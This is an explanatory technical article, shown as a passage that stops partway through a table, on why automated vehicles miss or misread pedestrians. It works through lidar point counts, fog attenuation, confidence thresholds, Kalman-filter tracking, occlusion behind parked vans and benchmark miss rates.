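# Why self-driving cars miss or misread pedestrians and obstacles, and how engineers test for this before public road use

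## How an automated vehicle detects, classifies and tracks objects

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes using readings from cameras and other sensors. To avoid a person in the road, the software has to detect that something is there, work out what it is, follow it from one moment to the next and estimate where it will be a few seconds later. Engineers call this part of the software perception. It produces a list of nearby objects with their positions, types and speeds, which largely determines whether the car brakes or keeps going.

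The software's list of objects can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a real object that is not on the list. A phantom object, or false positive, is an entry that does not correspond to a real obstacle, such as a puff of steam listed as one. The car can hit and kill a pedestrian it misses, or brake hard in front of following traffic because of a phantom. Engineers can usually reduce misses by making the software more sensitive, but this produces more phantoms.

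"Self-driving" is also used loosely for products that differ in who has to watch the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, defines the categories in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which it collects crash reports. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Driverless taxis run on an ADS, usually within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its engineers designed it. A prototype still counts as an ADS while a safety driver, a trained person who must take over when the system errs, sits at the wheel. Driver assistance may steer, brake or do both, but the human driver has to stay fully engaged. On the industry's scale of automation, driver assistance is Levels 1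 and 2 and an ADS is Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, though, the human may stop driving but has to take over when the system signals.

Much of the published test data concerns driver assistance, particularly automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. AEB backs up a driver who should be watching the road, so a bad AEB result is only indirect evidence about a driverless taxi, even where the two use similar sensors.

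### What each sensor measures

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at dusk, 30 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph. The car's software first receives raw sensor readings, which differ a good deal between sensors.

A camera captures finer detail than an automated vehicle's other sensors and is the only one that records colour, which makes it the best sensor for telling a person from a post. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from the geometry of the image (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). Darkness, glare and bad weather degrade the image, as do raindrops, grime and ice on the lens.

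Lidar emits laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives the distance to one point on a surface, and many of these points form a three-dimensional "point cloud". Lidar supplies its own light, so it works almost as well at dusk as in daylight. Fog and rain scatter or weaken the pulses, and dark, absorbent surfaces reflect little light.

Radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, and measures distance, direction and relative speed. Darkness and most bad weather have little effect on it, but its resolution is coarse. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of driving data, lists weak reflection from pedestrians and low sensitivity to stationary objects among radar's drawbacks. The person at the kerb may therefore appear as a clear shape in the camera image, a small group of lidar points and a faint radar echo.

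Developers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis in American cities, fits its newest vehicles with 17-megapixel cameras, lidar, high-resolution imaging radar and camera-cleaning systems. Tesla relies on cameras alone. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo found while training its models that visibility was far better with all three sensor types than with any of them removed. Waymo competes with Tesla and has not published this comparison, though the result is consistent with the physics of the sensors. Waymo also claims that its latest lidar works better in bad weather, whereas *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, rates lidar in general as poor in heavy rain, fog and snow.

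Occlusion occurs when something between a sensor and an object hides all or part of the object. No combination of these sensors gives a dependable view through a parked van, for example. The car's own body can also block a roof-mounted sensor's view of a person standing or lying too close to the bumper.

### From sensor readings to a track

Commercial developers publish few of their software's settings. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes nearly all of them, so this section uses it to follow the pedestrian through the next steps. The numbers below are Autoware's defaults and may differ widely from those in commercial vehicles.

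An automated vehicle first has to detect objects. The standard lidar setup in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* runs two detection methods in parallel. One is CenterPoint, a neural network that divides the space around the car into cells 0.32 metres wide, out to 76.8 metres in front, behind and to either side. It draws a box around each probable object, assigns it a type and a confidence score, and keeps the boxes that score at least 0.35. Seen from above, a pedestrian fills perhaps two of these cells, so Autoware offers an optional second network, meant especially for pedestrians and cyclists, with cells half as wide and a shorter range.

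The other method, clustering, needs no training on what people look like. It removes points that belong to the ground or match a stored map of the surroundings, then groups neighbouring points into objects without classifying them. It can therefore detect objects that the network has missed or has no category for. It discards groups of points that lie off the mapped lanes.

Classification assigns a type to each detected object. In practice, the network does this in the same pass as detection. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve types, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown". Several later steps apply different rules depending on the object's type.

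The software gets a new set of detection boxes every fraction of a second, but nothing in them shows which box is the same pedestrian as before. Data association matches new detections to objects already on the list. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this in real time, among many moving objects, as the central challenge of tracking. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* scores the possible pairings and picks the set with the highest total score, within limits that depend on object type. By default, a pedestrian detection must lie within 2 metres of the pedestrian it is matched to and cover no more than 2 square metres of ground. It can be matched to an object previously labelled a pedestrian, bicycle or motorcycle, but not to a car or an unknown object. If the network briefly labels a pedestrian "unknown", that detection cannot extend the pedestrian's existing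 record.

That record is the track. It links the detections of one object over time and yields the object's speed and heading, which a single lidar snapshot does not contain. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, a procedure that alternates between predicting and correcting. For position along one line, the correction is:

*new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)*

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the measurement becomes more reliable relative to the prediction. If a pedestrian was 1.00 metre from the kerb and walking away from it at 1.4 metres per second, the filter predicts a distance of 1.14 metres a tenth of a second later. If the new detection is at 1.20 metres and K is 0.5, the estimate becomes 1.17 metres, and the filter also raises its estimate of the walking speed slightly. A pedestrian moves so little between snapshots that small errors in the boxes can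 be larger than the movement, so the filter needs several detections to produce a usable speed.

When the detector misses an object, the filter can continue the track using prediction alone. By default, Autoware deletes such a track after one second. If the pedestrian then reappears, the tracker starts again with no history. Motional, a developer of driverless vehicles, reports that it has seen trackers of this kind fail after detection errors and occlusions, and notes that a Kalman filter works only from the immediately preceding state.

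Tracking also depends on the object's type. Autoware runs a pedestrian filter and a bicycle filter in parallel on the same object, so that a change of label between those two does not break the track. For an unknown object, it estimates a velocity but by default does not pass it on, so a person labeled "unknown" can reach the next step with a position but no velocity.

### From path prediction to braking

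Path prediction estimates where a tracked object will be in the next few seconds. The simplest method assumes the object will keep its present speed and heading. Engineers can check this rule easily, but it predicts poorly when people react to each other or change their minds. Stratil and colleagues report that learned models now dominate research. Autoware by default predicts paths from the lanes on its map. A pedestrian who pauses at the kerb is hard to predict with any of these methods, because someone about to step out can have the same position and speed as someone who will keep waiting.

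The planning software then searches for a route and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, and the control software converts these into steering and brake commands. If the pedestrian's path crosses the car's, the car should slow down. Autoware's planning software also receives two cruder inputs, the raw lidar points from obstacles and a grid that marks blind spots from which something might emerge. The planner may therefore still detect an object that has no box. But raw points don't include an object's type or predicted path, so they help more with something already in the lane than with someone about to walk into it.

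All of this takes time, during which the car keeps moving. The distance it needs to stop is:

*d = v·t + v² / (2a)*

Here *v* is the speed, *a* is the deceleration, and *t* is the reaction time, measured from when the pedestrian comes into view to when the brakes take effect. TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance*, from the Texas road-design manual, uses the same formula for human drivers.

At 30 mph the car covers 13.4 metres every second. Take a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 6.1 metres per second squared, which is the 20 feet per second squared of a worked example from NACTO, the association of North American city transport officials. The car travels 13.4 metres before it brakes and 14.8 metres while braking, 28.2 metres in all, and stops just short of the pedestrian 30 metres away. Now let the detection come half a second late. The car needs 34.9 metres, and it is still doing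 about 17 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. (Road designers allow much more room. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and gentler braking, TxDOT arrives at 60 metres for the same speed.)

*ADPerf* (2025), a study of delays in driving software, measured Autoware's detection pipeline in a simulator. The pipeline took 128 milliseconds on average, which allows about eight results a second, and the software dropped 6.8% of the lidar frames. At that rate, four missed detections in a row use up the half second that separates a stop from a collision in the example. A faster computer would presumably reduce both the delay and the share of dropped frames.

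### Systems that learn several steps in one network

The steps above form a modular design, in which a separate program performs each task and passes a readable result to the next. Someone investigating a collision can check in order whether the system drew a box around the pedestrian, what type it assigned, whether the track continued from one snapshot to the next, and whether the predicted path crossed the car's. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists this traceability among the main advantages of modular systems. A disadvantage is that an early mistake carries through to later steps. Each program also passes on only a summary, typically a box and a label, so the later steps lose whatever else the image showed about the person's posture or surroundings.

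Many newer systems avoid that loss by training one neural network to do several of the steps together. Some of these networks merge detection, tracking and prediction but still output objects that a person can inspect, though not always their tracks. Stratil and colleagues describe designs that hold each object's history in the network's internal numbers and give the object no persistent identity, so an investigator has no explicit track to examine. "End-to-end" systems learn the whole process, from sensor readings to a planned path or a steering command. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that take this approach. The purest end-to-end systems produce no list of objects. An investigator can see what went in and what the car did, and can replay the recording with changes to find out what would have altered the outcome, but cannot look up whether the software had detected a pedestrian.

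It is unclear how many cars on the road are that opaque, because the term "end-to-end" covers many designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term overloaded and observes that such systems often keep a good deal of internal structure. Waymo's system is one example. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a model trained end to end controls Waymo's commercial fleet. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that this model still produces explicit objects, and that separate onboard software checks each path it proposes. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system is too hard to understand to be safe at scale. Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in that claim, and, as Axios notes,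 its experience does not settle the matter.

The cause of a failure is probably easier to trace in a mixed design like Waymo's than in a fully end-to-end one, but harder than in a modular one. The car's records can show whether the pedestrian was on its list of objects, but they are weaker evidence of why the car acted as it did. The network also passes "embeddings", long strings of learned numbers with no plain meaning, directly from its perception part to the part that generates the path, so a correct entry for the pedestrian may not have influenced the path. Repairs are also harder to contain. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists the independent replacement of components among the benefits of modular designs. A jointly trained network loses much of that benefit because retraining it to fix one kind of miss can change its behaviour elsewhere, so engineers have to test the whole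 system again.

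## How sensor limits, thresholds and lost tracks cause failures

Engineers can predict many perception failures by calculation before any test drive. A lidar's beam spacing limits how much of a distant person it can measure, and a tracker's settings determine how long it needs to establish that the person is walking. Developers publish few of these numbers, so most of the calculations below use plausible assumed values.

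### How many lidar points land on a person

A lidar fires its pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them grow with distance. Suppose the pulses are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically. *MODISSA* (2021), which describes a test vehicle for optical sensors, gives almost the same spacing (0.18° by 0.4°) for the Velodyne HDL-64E, a lidar common in research. For a person of width *w* and height *h* at distance *d*, all in metres, the expected number of points is:

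*N = (57.3w / 0.2d) × (57.3h / 0.4d)*

A person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall spans 0.57° by 1.95° at a distance of 50 metres. That is enough for 2.9 columns and 4.9 rows of lidar pulses, or about 14 points. At 100 metres both angles halve and the average count drops to between 3 and 4. The count also becomes erratic, because one or two columns and two or three rows can land on the person, depending on where the beams fall.

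Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, tested four roadside lidars on cars, bicycles and e-bikes, and accepted a frame as valid only if at least 40 points fell on the target. With fewer points, the target was generally a sparse moving cluster, and they could not reliably determine its size, position and orientation from one snapshot. With the spacing above, a pedestrian falls below 40 points at just under 30 metres. The cut-off is a rule of thumb for larger objects, and a detector trained on pedestrians can probably work with fewer points. Still, *MODISSA* similarly reports that obstacles and movement remain detectable at longer distances but become increasingly hard to identify.

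This matters most at high speed. The car in the earlier braking example needs 28 metres to stop from 30 mph, and a pedestrian at that distance receives about 44 points. From 60 mph it needs 86 metres, and a pedestrian that far away receives about 5 points.

Better lidars put more points on a pedestrian. Possenti and colleagues list a 128-beam model with a vertical spacing of 0.1°, which would put about 56 points on the person at 50 metres and 14 at 100. The advertised number of beams can mislead, because a beam that passes over a person's head adds no points. Cui and colleagues therefore count only the beams that cross the target. By that measure, their 80-beam lidar did about three times as well as a hypothetical one with 80 evenly spaced beams. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes work with a cheap 16-beam lidar whose beams were 2° apart. At 50 metres, at most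 one of those beams would normally cross a standing adult.

Cameras sample much more densely. A 5-megapixel camera with an 81° field of view, like the one in the recordings Possenti and colleagues used, captures the same person at 50 metres with roughly 970 pixels.

### What darkness, glare, rain and smoke do

Darkness and glare mainly affect the camera. Cui and colleagues tested their lidars in sunshine at 28,256 lux and at night at 81 lux, and found little difference in the number of points recorded on a target. Direct sun saturates part of the camera's image sensor, and software can't recover detail from saturated pixels.

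Rain affects all three sensors. Even radar waves lose some strength in it, and a film of water on the radar's cover weakens them further. Reviews differ on how well lidar copes. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates it medium in rain and poor in fog, while *All You Need for Object Detection* rates it poor in bad weather in general.

Fog and smoke are worse for lidar, for a reason that a short calculation shows. Light fades exponentially as it passes through fog. A camera receives light that has crossed the fog once, whereas a laser pulse has to cross it twice:

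*camera contrast = e^(−σd)*  and  *lidar return = e^(−2σd)*

Here *σ* measures the density of the fog. Possenti and colleagues relate it to visibility *V* by *V = 3.912/σ*. If visibility is 100 metres, a person 50 metres away keeps 14% of their clear-air contrast, and the lidar return falls to 2% of its normal strength. These figures are a rough guide and not a detection range, because Possenti and colleagues use the formulas to grade simulated faults. Droplets close to the car also reflect pulses straight back. The lidar can therefore miss the person while recording a cluster of points where there is only fog.

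Fog and smoke have little effect on radar. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, explains that a 77-gigahertz radar wave is about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, too small to disturb it. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for smoke, which has already led to a recall at Zoox, a driverless-taxi company. In dense smoke, radar may be the only one of the three sensors still working properly, but *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) calls it unreliable for telling types of obstacle apart at long range. The car may then detect an object ahead without good evidence that it is a person.

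### Confidence thresholds

Suppose that during a drive down a busy street a detector draws 600 boxes around real people and 400 around shadows, posts and steam, with these confidence scores:

| Confidence score | Boxes around people | Phantom boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 20 | 250 |
| 0.35 to 0.60 | 60 | 120 |
| Above 0.60 | 520 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0.35, Autoware's default, the software misses 20 people and keeps 150 false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.60 cuts the false positives to 30 but raises the misses to 80. *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot–Pedestrians Interactions* (Tushe and Farooq, 2025) uses 0.6 for a pavement robot to remove false positives. Scores from different networks are not comparable, so this does not show that Autoware's setting is too low. Distant and partly hidden people tend to score low, so a higher threshold is likely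 to remove them first.

In *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019) varied the threshold for a car tracker on recorded drives. The number of phantoms (reported cars that weren't there) rose sharply as the share of real cars found approached 95%, and the tracker scored best overall when it found about 90% of them. That score penalises misses and phantoms equally, so a developer who tunes a pedestrian detector to maximise it accepts more misses than a safety engineer probably would.

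Even tiny error rates add up because the software checks for obstacles many times a second. At ten frames a second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it reports an object that isn't there in one frame out of 10,000, the car could brake for no reason 3.6 times an hour. At one in a million, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would still have 360 false detections a day.

Trackers filter out false detections by waiting to see whether they recur. Weng and colleagues' tracker creates a track only after matching a detection in several consecutive frames. If false detections appeared at random in one frame out of 100, three in a row would occur about once in a million. But the same check delays the tracking of real people. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames, it takes 3.7 frames on average to get three detections in a row. If it finds the pedestrian in only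 half the frames, it takes an average of 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds at 10 frames per second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 19 metres.

These calculations assume that detection errors are independent from frame to frame, which is doubtful. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a person in dark clothes against a dark wall will probably miss them again in the next frame. The same average miss rate of 10% might mean that the detector misses each pedestrian in about one frame in ten, leaving short gaps that a tracker can fill, or that it never detects one pedestrian in ten.

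### A crossing pedestrian in a Kalman filter

A simple Kalman filter assumes constant velocity and stores two estimates for each pedestrian, the distance from the kerb *x* and the walking speed *v*. For every new frame it first predicts, where *Δt* is the time since the last frame:

*x_pred = x + v·Δt*

*v_pred = v*

It then uses the new detection *z* to correct the position, as before, and the speed in the same way:

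*x_new = x_pred + K₁·(z − x_pred)*

*v_new = v_pred + K₂·(z − x_pred)*

The weights *K₁* and *K₂* depend on how uncertain the filter's estimates are. The filter keeps a variance for position (*A*), a variance for speed (*C*) and a term linking the two (*B*). In the predict step, *A* becomes *A + 2Δt·B + Δt²·C*, *B* becomes *B + Δt·C*, and *C* grows by *q*, a small allowance for changes of pace. The weights are then *K₁ = A/(A + R)* and *K₂ = B/(A + R)*, where *R* is the variance of the detector's position error. The correction multiplies *A* and *B* by *1 − K₁* and reduces *C* by *K₂* times the predicted value of *B*.

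Suppose a pedestrian walks off the kerb at 1.4 metres per second and the detector measures their position exactly every tenth of a second. The filter is set for a detector error of 0.1 metres (*R* = 0.01) and an initial speed uncertainty of 1 metre per second, with *q* = 0.01. At the first detection, *A* = 0.01, *B* = 0 and *C* = 1.

| Time (s) | Detection (m) | Prediction (m) | K₁ | K₂ | New position (m) | New speed (m/s) |
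|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | none | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 3.36 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 2.54 | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.89 | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.33 |

The estimated speed starts at zero, as it does for every new track in Weng and colleagues' tracker. Even with perfect detections, the filter here takes 0.4 seconds to get within 10% of the true speed.

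In this example, the car's path covers the part of the road between 2 and 4 metres from the kerb. At 0.5 seconds, the software predicts from the track that the pedestrian will be 3.35 metres from the kerb two seconds later, in front of the car, so the car should slow down. If the tracker deletes the track at this moment, perhaps because the detector has changed the pedestrian's label, the next detection, at 0.84 metres, starts a new track with a speed of zero. The software then predicts that the pedestrian will still be at 0.84 metres two seconds later, outside the car's path, and this prediction does not trigger braking. The software treats a pedestrian who is walking into the road as stationary, even though all the detections were correct.

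If the tracker loses the history after every third detection, its speed estimate cycles through 0, 0.47 and 0.94 metres per second and never reaches walking pace. Investigators found that resets of this kind happened repeatedly before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Some systems avoid starting with a velocity estimate of zero. The tracker in *Foundation4D* (2026), for example, also uses velocities that the detection network estimates. Radar can measure speed too, but only the part of the movement towards or away from the sensor. For someone 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side, walking straight across the road at 1.4 metres per second, that part is about 0.14 metres per second. Radar therefore helps least with crossing pedestrians, even though a speed estimate is most important for them.

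### Lost and mixed-up tracks

An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives a person a new identity or attaches one person's detections to someone else's track. In *Immortal Tracker*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause of these switches in recorded Waymo drives. The CenterPoint detector's tracker made 2,891 identity switches on vehicles. All but one happened because it dropped a track too early and opened a new one when the vehicle reappeared; in the other, it confused two vehicles.

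Trackers of this type commonly drop a track after fewer than five frames without a match, or under half a second at ten frames a second. A pedestrian walking behind a parked van is out of view for longer than that. Wang and colleagues changed the rule so that the tracker never deletes a track and keeps predicting where the object has gone. Vehicle identity switches fell to 114. The mismatch rate for pedestrians fell to 0.26%, from 0.94% with an otherwise identical tracker that dropped tracks after two frames, but it was still far above the 0.01% for vehicles.

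Keeping tracks improves safety less than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues' tracker outputs only the tracks that match a detection in the current frame, which stops it from reporting objects that aren't there. It therefore stores a hidden pedestrian's track but doesn't pass it to the software that plans the car's path. The car benefits only once the pedestrian reappears, when the track already includes their speed in the first frame.

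Keeping lost tracks for longer also relies on people moving as predicted. Nagy, Werghi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate State Estimation*, report that a filter's estimate can drift when an object does not move as assumed, particularly if the object is distant or hidden. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind the van at 1.4 metres per second, then turns back at the same speed. One second after the turn, the filter's prediction is 2.8 metres from the real position. This is beyond Autoware's 2-metre limit for a match, so the software would start a new track. Tushe and Farooq keep lost tracks for 50 frames and still report frequent identity mismatches after long occlusions.

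Trackers should confuse two people more often than two cars, since people walk close together. Two pedestrians might cross a road in opposite directions, each walking at 1.4 metres per second, and pass each other in the middle. A tenth of a second later, their predicted positions are only 0.28 metres apart across the road, not much more than the error in a typical detection. If one briefly hides the other, the tracker can easily attach the visible person's detection to the wrong track. The filter then estimates that the pedestrian walking into the car's lane has slowed down and turned round.

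Developers can later repair much of this in the recorded data. *Foundation4D* processes recorded drives in two passes, reconnecting broken tracks and using later detections to correct earlier estimates. A car on the road cannot use detections it has not made yet, so a clean track in the processed data does not prove that the car had one while driving.

### A child behind a parked van

A tracker can do nothing about a person no sensor has yet detected. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, worked out how close to a car's path a person can stand while a parked vehicle hides them completely. With slightly different symbols, their formula is:

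*D = g + w·(g + y) / (s + b)*

*D* is the hidden person's distance from the car's path, *g* the gap between the path and the parked vehicle, and *w* the width of the person. The sensor sits *y* metres in from the near side of the car and *b* metres behind its front bumper. The bumper is *s* metres from the far end of the parked vehicle.

In one example, the gap is 1 metre, the child is 0.3 metres wide, and the roof sensor is 0.95 metres from the side of the car and 1.5 metres behind the bumper. When the bumper is 15 metres from the far end of the van, *D* is 1.04 metres. A child walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that Graubohm and colleagues assume, becomes visible 0.65 seconds before stepping into the car's path. For a child running at 10 km/h, the time is 0.37 seconds. Both times start when the first sliver of the child appears, and a detector will usually need to see more than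 that.

Graubohm and colleagues assume that a car takes one second from first sight to braking, then decelerates at 6.5 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at 30 mph and first sees the walking child from 15 metres away, it covers 13.4 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the child at about 28 mph. From more than 27 metres away, the car could have stopped. From within about 9 metres, it would have passed before the child reached its path. Between those distances, the car might not stop in time even with a perfect detector.

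Slowing down in advance is one remedy. The highest speed from which the car can still stop within *s* metres, given a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, is:

*v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta*

This gives a limit of 20 mph at 15 metres from the end of the van, under 9 mph at 5 metres, and about 2 mph at 1 metre. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car obeying such a limit in a narrow street with three parked recreational vehicles. It slowed almost to a standstill at each one and took 29.1 seconds to cover a stretch that otherwise took 16.8. With worst-case assumptions, including icy roads and people sprinting out, it took 76 seconds. They conclude that a car cannot both avoid all such collisions and keep up with normal traffic, and that developers should not decide alone how much risk to accept. The second conclusion is a political judgement, but the figures show that someone has to choose between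 speed and risk.

Keeping further away is more effective where there is room. Doubling the gap to 2 metres raises the warning time from 0.65 to about 1.3 seconds. Sensors at the front corners of the car get a view past a van sooner than a roof sensor does, but a roof sensor has a view over a low car. Pedestrians can also emerge from behind traffic that has stopped in the next lane, a case that *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses.

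### Objects missing from the training data

A detection network learns from labelled examples and can assign only the types its developers gave it. If something looks unlike all the examples, the network may give it a low score, so that the threshold removes it, or give it the wrong label with a high score. Either could happen to a person who is wearing a bulky costume or lying in the road.

Collecting more data helps only slowly. Nobody knows how many kinds of unusual object there are, but suppose for illustration that there are 1,000, and that a car meets each kind once every 10 million kilometres on average. It then meets one of the thousand an average of once every 10,000 kilometres. After *M* million kilometres of recording, the probability that a given kind is still missing from the data is *e^(−M/10)*, which is 37% after 10 million kilometres and 5% after 30 million. After the first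 10 million, a car would still meet one of the missing kinds about every 27,000 kilometres.

Clustering lidar points, as Autoware does, is a sensible backup because it requires no training examples. But it needs enough points to work with, and an object 100 metres away may return only three or four. Autoware also leaves out the velocity of unknown objects by default, so an unfamiliar object moving into the road can appear stationary.

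Using a sensor that the detector was not trained on can also cause failures. *MODISSA* suggests that its pedestrian detection network may not have performed well when the spacing of lidar points changed. If so, a developer who fits a new lidar may need to retrain the detector even if the streets and pedestrians are the same.

### Why several sensors can fail together

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose dense smoke or fog is present 1% of the time and makes each system miss half of all pedestrians, while each misses 0.5% the rest of the time. Each system still misses about 1% overall, but both miss the same pedestrian about once in 400 cases, 25 times as often. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures.

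Possenti and colleagues argue that methods for combining sensor data often assume that sensors fail independently. They consider this reasonable for some conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar. They are more worried about faults inside the car. If a camera has shifted by 1° in its mounting, it points 0.87 metres to one side at a distance of 50 metres, which is more than the width of a person. The pedestrian in the camera image then no longer lines up with the lidar's cluster of points, and the software may treat them as two uncertain objects instead of one certain one, even though each sensor appears to work properly when checked separately.

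Timing errors have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues simulate faults in which camera and lidar frames arrive between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds late. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 0.1 seconds and 10.7 metres in 0.8 seconds. They also simulate a camera that fails silently and repeats its last good frame, so a walking pedestrian appears to stand still.

Adding sensors does little to prevent failures that affect all of them at once, such as when a parked van blocks their view. A single network that combines camera and lidar data can also fail to recognise an unusual object, even when both sensors have recorded it clearly. Software that detects when a sensor has become unreliable offers some protection. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) proposes this for vehicles in smoky tunnels, using the number and distribution of lidar points to detect the problem so that the vehicle can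 rely more on radar. The method is for estimating the vehicle's own position, which is an easier task for radar than recognising a pedestrian.

### How a wrong class leads to a wrong path

The software often predicts an object's path from its type. Cars mostly follow lanes, while pedestrians, as Tushe and Farooq point out, stop suddenly, change direction quickly and move in groups. If the software mislabels an object, it can therefore predict the wrong path even when it has the correct position and speed.

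A person pushing a bicycle across the road at 1.4 metres per second is 0.7 metres from the kerb. If the software labels them "pedestrian" and extends their present motion, it predicts that in two seconds they will be 3.5 metres from the kerb, in the car's path. If it labels them "bicycle" and assumes that bicycles ride along the lane, it predicts that they will still be 0.7 metres from the kerb, an error of 2.8 metres, which is more than the width of most cars.

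The detected heading can also be wrong. Weng and colleagues found detection boxes that pointed nearly opposite to the track, so their tracker turns the track by 180° when the two headings differ by more than 90°. This keeps the headings consistent, but if the new detection is wrong, the track now points backwards. Software that uses heading to predict movement would then predict that a person stepping into the road will return to the kerb.

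Even with the correct label, the car can predict the wrong path. If the pedestrian stops at the edge of the lane, a constant-velocity prediction is again wrong by 2.8 metres after two seconds, and the car brakes for someone who is waiting. A developer can reduce unnecessary braking by assuming that people at the kerb will wait, but the car will then react later to those who step out.

### What these calculations leave out

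These calculations don't measure how often the failures happen. At some distances and speeds, the car is certain to hit a child who steps out from behind the van, but the risk depends on how often children do so, and Graubohm and colleagues note that they would need that frequency to quantify it. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity of their simulated faults against damaged sensors. The result in the smoke example depends heavily on how often smoke is present, which has to be measured. If smoke were present 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, and nothing else changed, both systems would miss the same pedestrian about once in 3,600 cases instead of once in 400.

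## Experiments on recorded camera and lidar data

Researchers measure how often a detector fails by running it on recorded drives in which annotators have drawn a box around each pedestrian. They can give several detectors the same images and count the misses separately for children, people at night or people behind parked cars. Weng, Wang and their colleagues used recorded drives in this way to study thresholds and identity switches. Studies of which pedestrians a detector misses tend to use camera images, in which an annotator can recognise a child or a bent knee.

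### Scoring a miss

A detector rarely draws exactly the same box as an annotator, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether the two match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

*IoU = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes*

Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 15 pixels to the right, the IoU is 0.45. Researchers normally require an IoU of at least 0.5, so they count the 10-pixel error as a detection and the 15-pixel error as a miss, although a car might well brake in both cases.

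The miss rate is the share of annotated pedestrians without a matching box:

*miss rate = misses / (misses + detections)*

It depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 34,720 images from 31 European cities, which contained 194,909 annotated pedestrians. Four of the detectors had these miss rates:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
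|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

YOLOv12-S, a detector that also recognises many other kinds of object, misses less than half as many people as MGAN at a threshold of 0.25 but considerably more than MGAN at 0.75. A comparison of detectors therefore means little unless it states the threshold. The table also doesn't show the phantom detections that accompany the low miss rates on the left. At a threshold of zero, every phantom is kept.

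### Why one average hides the dangerous misses

To avoid relying on a single threshold, researchers usually report a "log-average miss rate". They measure the miss rate at nine threshold settings, ranging from 0.01 to one false positive per image, and take the geometric mean. By convention, they leave out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible, and call the remaining pedestrians the "reasonable" subset.

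Feifel, Franke and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022, posted online in 2025), argue that this score is a poor guide to safety. It leaves out people who are less than 65% visible. F2DNet scores 8.7% on the reasonable subset of CityPersons, a widely used set of street images, but 32.6% on these less visible people. Most of the people the score includes are far away, so a detector can improve its score by finding more distant people on the pavement without getting better at finding someone just in front of the car.

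Feifel and colleagues propose sorting pedestrians by what makes them hard to detect. They use labels that assign every pixel of an image to a person or a type of object. If less than 60% of a pedestrian's box shows that pedestrian, they check what fills the rest. In the CityPersons test images, this gives five groups:

| Group | Who is in it | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible and close | 348 |
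| Background | Clearly visible and further away | 1,269 |
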